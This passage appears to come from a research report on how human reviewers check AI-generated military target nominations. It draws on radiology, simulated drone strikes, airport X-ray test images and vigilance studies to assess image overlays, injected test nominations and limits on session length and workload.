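|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

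Experience helped readers in both studies, but it fully protected the most senior ones only on the brain scans. Chance could explain part of this difference, because each brain-scan percentage comes from only 30 judgements. The kind of advice may also contribute. A reader can inspect a marked blood vessel and see that it is harmless, but a suggested rating sums up the whole image and gives the reader nothing specific to check, much like the green border in Goh's experiment. If so, showing only a confidence score next to a nomination may be riskier than showing a box drawn on the image.

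The brain-scan study better shows the effect of the software's mark because it compares the same scans with and without it. The mammogram percentages come from different images, and those with wrong suggestions may have been somewhat harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that Dratsch's system was simulated and that its figures can't be applied directly to practice. The AI was also wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, so readers had more reason to stay alert than most target reviewers would have.

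### Changing a verdict after machine advice

The radiologists in Dratsch's study could see the suggestion when they gave their rating. In two experiments on military-style tasks, researchers asked people to commit to an answer before they received the machine's suggestion.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated a series of drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Every picture had a symbol that meant "enemy" or "civilian". One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, and nobody told them during the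 task whether their answers had been right.

| | 135 students, in the laboratory | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

Participants could look at the picture again for as long as they liked, but it no longer had the symbol that would have settled the question, so they had to rely on their memory of something they had seen for less than a second. The experiment therefore measures how readily people give up an uncertain memory when a machine contradicts it, not how well they check evidence that is still available. The closest situation in targeting is that of a reviewer who saw a short video clip and can't replay it. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the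 task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for identifying threats.

Students who kept their answer against the robot's advice had been 66% confident on average. Those who gave way had been 49% confident and were no surer of the new answer, which suggests that reviewers should record their confidence as well as their verdict. The robot's appearance made little difference. Among the online participants, 67.9% of answers changed when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when the disagreement appeared in a plain text box.

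People were also more reluctant to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm someone may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold back. This is mildly encouraging, since a nomination is a proposal to attack. However, participants had seen pictures of children and of drone strike damage just before the task, and a reviewer in the middle of a long shift may not have those consequences as vividly in mind.

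In the easier rounds of the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, the picture of the aircraft showed every feature participants needed to find the right answer. In those rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice at an estimated rate of 8.3% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets' odds of switching to the wrong answer were about 60% lower than the public's.

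These figures are much lower than Holbrook's, but Holbrook's cover only the rounds in which the robot disagreed, while Kahn's also include rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake and had nothing to change. If people started out right as often as they had in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), then cadets abandoned about 11% of their correct answers to follow wrong advice, and the public about 35%. The true rates are probably lower if people improved after practice.

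Even on this rougher comparison, the cadets kept their correct answers far more often than Holbrook's participants did. One plausible reason is that the cadets had evidence they could check, but the tasks and the people differed in many other ways. It is also unclear why the cadets did better than the public. Kahn and colleagues think military training may have helped, although they can't show it. Neither knowledge of AI nor accuracy in practice predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets started out more sceptical. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. They had also volunteered, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

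### Before, beside or instead

The simplest change to the workflow is to have reviewers record a verdict on the raw image before the overlay appears. Everyone in Holbrook's and Kahn's experiments gave a first answer, so neither study can show how much accuracy this step adds or how much time it takes. Holbrook's results show that the step isn't enough on its own, because people who had no way of checking their first answer abandoned it more than half the time.

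The written record may be more useful than any effect on the reviewer's own judgement. If a reviewer rejects a nomination and then approves it after seeing the software's label, a supervisor can see the change and ask for another opinion. It would also help to know why the reviewer changed the decision. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who judged mammograms, reassessed them with AI and explained any changes. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between seeing something they had overlooked without the AI, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A target reviewer could likewise be required to name the feature in the image that justified a change, and citing the software's label would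 not be enough.

Unlike participants in these experiments, a reviewer who opens a file of nominations already knows the software's verdict on each, because the software nominates only objects it has judged to be targets. Hiding the box removes the details, but the reviewer still knows what the software recommended. To get an independent first verdict, the army would have to mix in images that the software had not flagged. If these made up half of the queue, reviewers would have twice as many images to judge. If they made up a fifth, the extra work would be only 25%, but reviewers would soon learn that the software's answer was usually "target". The extra images might also reveal real targets that the software had missed.

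Another possible drawback of a first verdict is that it might make people stubborn. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds with an AI adviser, and the public in 45.1%. These figures don't show how often a first verdict stopped someone from accepting a useful correction, because the measure counts anyone who kept their first answer. That probably includes many people who were already right, since the totals behind the percentages are so close to the number of all such rounds.

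Another option is to show the overlay only on request. Holbrook and colleagues propose this for life-or-death decisions, along with a compulsory period of thought before any advice appears. Both are examples of cognitive forcing, which makes a person reason before accepting a recommendation. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals, a task very different from deciding on a strike. Busy reviewers might also request the overlay every time out of habit, or never request it and lose its help.

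Adding an explanation of the software's reasoning may backfire. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. It also found that the best designs get people to verify the output for themselves.

Working from raw imagery alone would add the most time when the reviewer has to search a wide area, as the uncued mines in Yeh's experiment show. In target review the software has already located the object, so the reviewer could receive the coordinates, or a pointer at the edge of the frame, without a box across the object. Keeping the raw image beside the marked one would take little extra time and prevent the overlay from hiding details. It would do less to stop the overlay from steering the reviewer's attention, because the reviewer would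 see the software's answer at the same time as the evidence.

On balance, the experiments support showing the raw image first and the overlay afterwards, with the raw image still available for checking. The evidence is indirect because it shows the harm done by wrong marks but doesn't compare this workflow with the usual one. For planned targets, a second judgement adds little time to a review that may take days. For a fleeting target, it could take as long as the original decision, and a commander would need better evidence of the benefit before accepting the delay.

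### Where overlays help and raw imagery does not

People also miss things that software finds. The trainee radiologists sometimes changed a rating because the AI drew their attention to a real finding. Huegli's airport screeners caught 90% to 93% of the bombs although their software framed only 75% of them, so they found many that the software missed and rarely dismissed a correct frame. An army that removed all overlays might reject more false nominations but overlook more real targets and more civilians.

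People can also be wrong when the machine is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A workflow that teaches people to distrust the machine would not have prevented this mistake.

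The value of raw imagery against deception depends on what the enemy has changed. Raw imagery should help most against a pattern that confuses only the software. It should also help reviewers recognize ordinary lookalikes, such as the harmless blood vessels in the brain-scan study, if the picture is clear enough to tell them apart.

Showing reviewers unmarked imagery offers little protection against an inflatable launcher that looks real to a person. The forged CT scans fooled radiologists who saw them without software marks. If an enemy has altered the sensor feed before it reaches the reviewer, the unmarked image will contain the forgery too.

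## Test images in airport X-ray screening

An army needs to find out how many false nominations its reviewers catch. Airports have the same problem with weapons in luggage. A screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb, so their ordinary work doesn't show whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which merges stored X-ray pictures of weapons into the images of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. It is the best-documented way to test reviewers with inserted targets, and researchers have examined more than a million responses to it.

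### How the tests work

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe the procedure at one European airport.

1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray pictures of weapons. This airport had one library for each of its two types of X-ray machine, with about 1,000 pictures in each. Most showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other banned items. Each item appeared from four angles.
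2. As bags go through the machine, the software occasionally picks a picture at random and merges it into the image of a real bag at a random position. It did this to 2.9% of images. The usual range is 1% to 4%.
3. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button.
4. The system immediately shows whether the weapon was a test. If the screener doesn't react in time, a message reports the miss.
5. After a test, the screener inspects the same image again without the added weapon, because the bag might also contain a real one. If the alarm was not a test, staff search the bag by hand or check it for traces of explosive.
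6. The system stores each hit or miss under the screener's login. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a set threshold need extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

A second version exists for hold baggage, the suitcases that travel in the aircraft's hold. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that hold-baggage screeners often work out of sight of the passengers and their luggage, so the system can show them a complete, prepared image of a bag that doesn't exist. This would fail at a checkpoint, where the screener can see which bag is on the belt. Some of the complete images can show harmless bags, so the airport can measure false alarms as well as hits.

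### Why people miss rare items

The tests are also meant to counter the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses happened because people who had answered "nothing there" dozens of times in a row pressed that key again just before noticing the target. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food, and let half of them press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

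| Images containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity may not be a general cause of high miss rates. Their test was small, with ten people per group and only 20 rare targets per person. Wolfe's group replied in 2009 with harder searches, and Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the chance to correct or confirm an answer did not remove the effect of rarity in those searches. Both results make sense if people in a quick, easy task often see the target a moment too late, while in a hard task they never recognise it. A button that withdraws an approval would cost an army almost nothing and would help a reviewer who notices a missing shadow one second after approving, but it would not help a reviewer who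 took the decoy for a launcher.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be somewhat too high.

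The same shift would make target reviewers slower to reject false nominations. How much slower is harder to say, because it depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found bigger shifts in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared searches in which 80% or 20% of the images contained a target. With feedback, people missed more targets when they were rare. Without feedback, they did not reliably miss more but raised more false alarms, perhaps because they worried about overlooking something. Target reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate the problem. Some of the problem probably remains without feedback, though, since Fleck and Mitroff's participants received none and still missed 31% of the rare tools.

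Detection also depends on how often each type of item appears. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not trained screeners, but if reviewers behave similarly, they would be most likely to miss a type of decoy that the enemy has used only once or twice, even if they see other decoys every day.

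### Making targets more common

The obvious remedy is to show people more targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried in 2007, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer. According to Chen and Howe, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images, in which half the images had targets, among 1,000 luggage images, of which 2% had targets. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

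In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues tested whether newly trained airport screeners would find more banned items after a burst of images in which such items were common. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that banned items were rare in the first three sets of images, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. Screeners found more of them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last. Practice could explain part of this, because screeners always saw the last set after the others. Chen and Howe report that the burst improved the screeners' sensitivity and made them more willing to report a weapon. They also cite research in which the effects of a burst faded within a few dozen images.

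A burst of tests takes people away from real work, and spreading single tests through the session avoids this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. The researchers mixed 50 test images, all containing a T, into 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained one. After students answered each test image, the T was circled. With the test images added, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images without raising more false alarms, and the spaced tests worked about as well as a burst. With either method, students took about 8% longer over ordinary images that had no T.

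The improvement was limited to the type of target in the tests. When students had to look for both a T and an O, and all the test images contained the same letter, they found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that the tests had drawn people's gaze towards objects resembling the tested target. Feedback helped but was not essential. Detection of the letter that appeared in most of the tests rose from 70.5% to 78.9% on average, and it improved with or without feedback. Detection of the letter that appeared in only a fifth of the tests improved only in the group that received feedback.

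Becker's test images made up a sixth of all images, far more than the share at airports, and a T is easy to recognise once someone looks straight at it. Chen and Howe set a harder task. Students looked for blurred discs, which stood for tumours, and had to ignore sharp-edged ones, which stood for harmless lumps. Only 4% of the ordinary images contained a tumour, but test images raised the overall share to 44%. Students probably found more tumours than under a system of two readers and no test images, but their false alarms nearly tripled to around 20%. Their ability to tell images with tumours from those without stayed about the same, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

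The earlier example of a reviewer with $d' = 2.17$ illustrates what this could mean for targeting. Suppose staff add 30 false test nominations to that reviewer's batch of 1,000, raising the share of false nominations from 2% to 4.9%. If the reviewer adjusts the criterion by exactly as much as the new share justifies, the catch rate rises from 70% to about 83% and the false-rejection rate from 5% to about 11%. The reviewer then catches about 17 of the 20 real deceptions instead of 14, but holds back about 60 more valid targets. A commander might well accept that trade-off, but the more closely the decoys resemble real targets, the more valid targets the reviewer will hold back for each extra deception caught.

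Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which airports that had adopted test images detected more threats than airports that had not. They add that performance data from the system are classified, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which settings work best.

Another remedy is to give people false feedback about their own record. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) includes a mammogram task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too willing to report a cancer, according to Caruso and colleagues. If an army tried this, its reviewers might stop believing true feedback.

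### How many tests a fair score needs

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 test images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They first examined the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck, such as drawing an easy image. At a reliability of 0.7, luck accounts for 30% of the variation.

Longer tests are more reliable. If a test has reliability $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test $k$ times as long:

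$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{r_k\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-r_k)}.$$

The formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 test images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. To reach 0.8, the test must be $(0.8 \times 0.3)/(0.7 \times 0.2) \approx 1.71$ times as long, or about 171 images. The last column of the table follows the guidance that Buser and colleagues cite.

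| Reliability | Test images per person | Total images at 2.9% injection | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | about 3,450 | A first indication, or comparing groups |
| 0.8 | 171 | about 5,900 | Minimum for decisions about one person |
| 0.9 | 386 | about 13,300 | Preferable for decisions about one person |

Airport screeners spend 3 to 5 seconds on a typical bag, so inspecting 3,450 images takes roughly four hours. A target reviewer who assesses 20 nominations a day would need about 170 working days to reach even the first row. Injecting more tests would shorten this, but it would also take more of the reviewer's time and make the tests less like normal work.

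The image library must also be difficult enough. Over the four years, the airport's average hit rate rose, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. By then most screeners were scoring near the top, so their scores differed little. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just learned the pictures. Hofer and Schwaninger found the same problem in 2005. Seven months of scores from an easy checkpoint library never reached a reliability of 0.6, while scores from a harder hold-baggage library reached 0.7 within a month.

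An army may care more about a unit's overall catch rate than about ranking its reviewers, and measuring the overall rate takes far fewer tests per person. For a catch rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent tests, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Suppose ten reviewers each receive 40 test nominations and together catch 80% of the 400. The standard error is 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 84%. For a single reviewer, the margin is about 12 points either way, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the individual scores a reliability of only 0.48. The army would therefore know fairly well how the unit performs on these tests long before it had enough results to justify retraining any one member. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if, for example, half of them show the same inflatable launcher.

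### Whether the scores predict real detection

Because a reliable score could still measure the wrong skill, Buser and colleagues compared screeners' test-image scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of the items. The odds of catching an item were about 46% higher for each standard deviation increase in test-image score, equivalent to catching about 85% of items instead of 79%.

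That relationship is real but modest. The difficulty of the covert test mattered more, since the odds of detection were 88% lower for the most complex tests than for the simplest. The scores came from the six months before and the six months after each covert test, so the result shows that scores and detection are correlated, but not that past scores predict later detection. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mitroff and others that found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

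Screeners caught more of the test images than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of real weapons. Unrealistic images could be one reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images from their own airport. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a weapon where no terrorist would hide it. In some images the weapon seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay at an odd angle to the objects around it.

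*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), by the same research group, measured how much the flaws helped. 83 other screeners searched the images, mixed with harmless ones. Weapons at odd angles were easier to find, but weapons that passed through solid objects were not. Odd angles occurred in about one image in six and lowered the miss rate for those images by about 6.5 percentage points. Without this flaw, the researchers estimate, the airport's overall miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The estimate comes from a statistical model of existing images, because the researchers didn't add or remove flaws. Still, such a small difference suggests that screeners were mostly looking for weapons rather than bad editing.

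Images of simple, uncluttered bags inflated the scores much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left those images out, the detection rate was about 10 points lower. A terrorist would presumably pick a cluttered bag, just as an enemy would avoid leaving a decoy alone in an empty field. Anyone building a test library should therefore worry more about where to place the false item than about editing the image perfectly.

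### Test nominations for target review

In target review, the injected item would be a false nomination that the reviewer should reject. The reliance drills proposed in 2024 follow a similar idea. Experience from airports helps show what a permanent programme would need.

Like hold-baggage screeners, most target reviewers never see the object itself, so staff could prepare complete test files in advance and discard any with obvious flaws. They could film the army's own inflatable launchers with the drones it uses on operations, which would avoid most editing problems. They should also film real launchers and include some files in which approval is correct. Hofer and Schwaninger found that checkpoint screeners raised alarms on 0% to 19% of bags without a test image. A reviewer who rejects a fifth of everything would have an unfair advantage on a test containing only false nominations.

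The most serious difference from airport screening is that a test nomination the reviewer misses becomes an approved target. An airport takes no risk when a screener misses a test image, because the weapon was never in the bag. In target review, staff have to withdraw the test before anyone assigns a weapon to it. A "test" label on the file is too weak a safeguard, since it can get lost when someone copies the file. A safer method would be for the software that assigns weapons to accept only nominations on a separate list of real ones. A missing entry would then hold back a valid target instead of releasing a false one. Using coordinates on the army's own training range would add protection, but a reviewer who checked the map might recognise the test.

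When a single crew finds, approves and strikes a target within minutes, there is no safe time to withdraw a fake one. Such crews should be tested in exercises or replays of old missions. Planned targets allow more time but are harder to fake, because a reviewer may check the file against several agencies' records. A convincing test would need matching false records in each agency's database, where analysts could later mistake them for intelligence. Using a sealed copy of the databases would avoid this, but it would test people outside their normal work.

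Immediate feedback could also be dangerous. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who learn that an image contains no test item may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A target reviewer might likewise reject a real decoy, learn that it was not a test and withdraw the objection. The software should therefore record the verdict before it gives feedback. Every rejected target that was not a test should then be checked against another source, just as airport staff search a bag after an alarm.

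Becker's results make the choice of test items especially important. Tests that contain only inflatable launchers may help reviewers spot those launchers but not outdated records or altered sensor data. The test library should cover each type of deception, including new types soon after troops first find them. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year, which would probably be too slow against an enemy who changes methods every few months, because reviewers could keep improving on decoys that the enemy no longer uses. Buser and colleagues also recommend replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

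Reviewers whose careers depend on their scores have a reason to game them. They might warn each other about a test file in circulation, or look for clues outside the imagery, such as a target with no history in the database. Asking reviewers to name the feature that made them reject a nomination would make guesses and tips less useful. Using the scores mainly to judge units, equipment and procedures would also give individuals less reason to cheat, and would take fewer tests than judging individuals.

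Test nominations can't measure how many real targets the software fails to flag. To estimate that, staff could add known targets, such as a launcher under a net, to the raw imagery before the software processes it. They would then count how many the software flags and how many of the rest people find when they search a sample of the unflagged imagery. The correct response in this test is to report a target, as it is at an airport. If staff merge the launcher into operational imagery, someone has to inspect the same scene again without it, in case a real target is nearby. Merging is also risky in this test because the software might react to editing flaws that people don't notice. Footage of the army's own hidden vehicles would be more trustworthy but expensive to collect, so the sample would probably be small. If searchers found half of 50 hidden vehicles, the 95% confidence interval for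 their detection rate would run from about 36% to 64%.

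## Limits on time and workload for people who inspect images

Test nominations can show a commander how many deceptions reviewers miss, but not why they miss them. Fatigue and haste are obvious possible causes. An army could limit how long a person inspects images without a break, cap how many nominations each person handles, or set a minimum time for each nomination. Each rule needs its own evidence, because fatigue and haste can occur separately.

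### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly.

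Many later experiments found a similar decline, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that the performance of Mackworth's observers declined less or not at all when they were given a half-hour break, feedback on their performance or even a telephone call. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues note that little of the research behind such limits comes from real workplaces. They counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four of people doing their actual jobs. Two of the four were of radar operators. One, a brief wartime report, found a decline after 30 minutes for submarines and 45 for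 aircraft. The other, a later study of 16 operators that mixed simulated signals into live air traffic, found no decline.

How much detection declines over time depends on the task. A double jump of the clock hand lasted only a moment, so anyone who glanced away missed it. In a 1971 review of the evidence, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline if the signal stays in view. A reviewer with a still image can look again, while an analyst following live drone video may get only one chance to see a brief clue. The decline also tends to be steeper when events come quickly.

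The effect of complexity is less clear. In one experiment, people's performance began to decline almost immediately when they watched three displays at once. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. Steady performance over a shift therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer has a high catch rate.

Researchers also disagree about whether people lose sensitivity over time or adopt a stricter criterion. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, whereas reviews from the 1970s had mainly attributed the decline to a stricter criterion. *The vigilance decrement* adds a third possibility, that people stop attending to the display for a while. This lowers both hits and false alarms, so the usual formulas can make it look like a change in sensitivity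 and criterion.

*Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the criterion explanation. People watched a stream of images and judged whether each had stayed on the screen for a short or a long time. Only a tenth were long. As the task went on, people answered "long" less often for both long and short images. Their criterion rose, but their sensitivity did not reliably change.

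If target reviewers shift in the same way, they will approve more nominations, both true and false, as a session goes on. Rest might reverse this, but so might injected test targets, which encourage people to report more. Rest is a more obvious remedy for lost sensitivity than for this shift.

### The 20-minute limit at airports

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage should normally inspect X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. They must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images, though they can do other work at the checkpoint. An earlier version of the rule (European Commission, 2013) set the same times but applied only when images arrived in an uninterrupted flow.

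The figure does not come from research on X-ray images. It probably derives from laboratory studies of vigilance, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), but Buser bases this on a conversation with an airport security expert.

In their 2020 laboratory experiment *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested the 20-minute limit. They had 71 professional screeners inspect images of cabin baggage for an hour in each of two sessions. One in eight bags contained a weapon in one session, and half did in the other. One group of screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, while the other worked without breaks.

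Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and the breaks did not affect detection. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners needed to warm up or get used to the test. When weapons were rarer, the screeners raised fewer false alarms after the first 20 minutes, which again suggests a stricter criterion. People who worked without breaks reported more distress, and Buser notes that this could affect their performance over time.

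A laboratory test cannot settle the matter, because a missed bomb endangers nobody. Even the rarer weapons were also far more common in the laboratory than at a real checkpoint. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, therefore followed 41 screeners at an international airport for about four months. They let 22 of them screen for up to an hour, or stop earlier if they felt tired, while the other 19 kept to the usual limit. Both groups worked in a separate room near the checkpoint and had at most 20 seconds to decide on each bag. Together they inspected 436,512 images, including thousands of test images.

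The long-session group caught 85.5% of the test images and the other group caught 85.7%. Within the long sessions, detection held steady over time when screeners handled images at a low or average rate, but fell when the rate was high. At a rate one standard deviation above average, the researchers' model implies that screeners would catch about 84% of test images after an average time on the task and 81% after one standard deviation longer. Screeners also worked faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on.

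An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same combination of effects. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and, according to Buser and colleagues, to 87% after 30. The hit rate stayed stable when they handled fewer images a minute.

Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Their results support this only for screeners who can stop when they choose. The long sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, and the screeners reported that the work became hard after about 39 minutes. Tired screeners who have to stay until the end may do worse. Individual differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined.

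A limit of about half an hour at a time would be a sensible precaution for army reviewers who watch live video or work through a fast queue. There is little reason to think that reviewers start to fail at the 20-minute mark. Spending an afternoon comparing records for one planned target is a different job, and neither the clock experiments nor the airport studies show when someone doing it needs a break.

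### Mammograms in reverse order

Breast screening in England provided a much larger test of whether fatigue affects detection. Two specialists read each woman's mammograms, which are grouped in batches. If both read a batch in the same order and tire along the way, the last women in the batch get two tired readers. Reversing the order for one specialist should give every woman at least one relatively fresh reader.

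Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether two readers find more cancer when they go through a batch of images in opposite orders. Their trial, CO-OPS, covered 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres, and software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, excludes the gain of 0.05 points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women, that the researchers had hoped for. Changing the order also made no reliable difference to how many women the readers called back for further tests or how often they disagreed.

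The likely reason is that detection did not decline during a batch; a reader was about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th woman as in the first. But most batches were short, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes.

Many readers went through several batches in a row, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could later use the trial's records to study longer sessions. They followed readers through as many as 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most readers over two hours. As they went on, the proportion of cancers they found did not reliably change, but they called back fewer women and worked faster.

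| Position since last break | Women called back | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The readers who worked in reverse order showed the same pattern, so it cannot be explained simply by the women at the end of a batch being easier to assess. The pattern also remained when the researchers counted any gap of more than ten minutes as a break, instead of only longer pauses.

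Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers recall women on slight suspicion, so when they become somewhat stricter, they mainly recall fewer healthy women without missing more cancers. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, however, false recalls fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, and cancers found also fell by 5%. Norwegian readers spent less time on each case, and faster reading explained about a sixth of the fall in cancers found in the researchers' model.

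A target reviewer could be in either position. In the earlier example, a reviewer catches 70% of false nominations and rejects 5% of valid ones. If the false-rejection rate fell by 30%, about as much as the English recall rate fell, and sensitivity stayed the same, the catch rate would drop to about 64%. In a batch of 1,000 nominations with 20 false ones, roughly one more deception would get through and about 15 fewer valid targets would be held back. Some commanders would welcome that trade-off, but they should know about it.

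Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue against fixed limits in breast screening and would let readers choose when to stop. That advice suits specialists who control their own pace, but it is less suitable for reviewers who receive images faster than they can inspect them. Their situation is closer to the high-workload condition at the airport.

### A cap on the number of nominations

None of these studies tested a cap by having one group of screeners or readers stop after a certain number of images while another group continued. In the mammogram records, the number of cases and the time spent rose together, so the records can't show which matters. They do show that reading 200 cases in one session need not reduce detection.

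Breast screening readers in England have a minimum workload. They must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year to stay in practice. CLAHRC WM, a health research partnership in the English Midlands, reported that the CO-OPS team suggested batches of up to 60 cases would probably help, since false alarms fell as readers worked through them. A low cap on target nominations might deprive reviewers of practice and the chance to settle into the work.

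The airport studies indirectly support limiting the pace, but they can't show that a cap would work. Buser's team measured workload as the number of images a screener inspected per minute. A long queue can raise that number, but so can a careless screener who rushes. Some of the apparent harm from a high workload may therefore come from screeners who hurry regardless of the queue. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to control how fast the images arrive.

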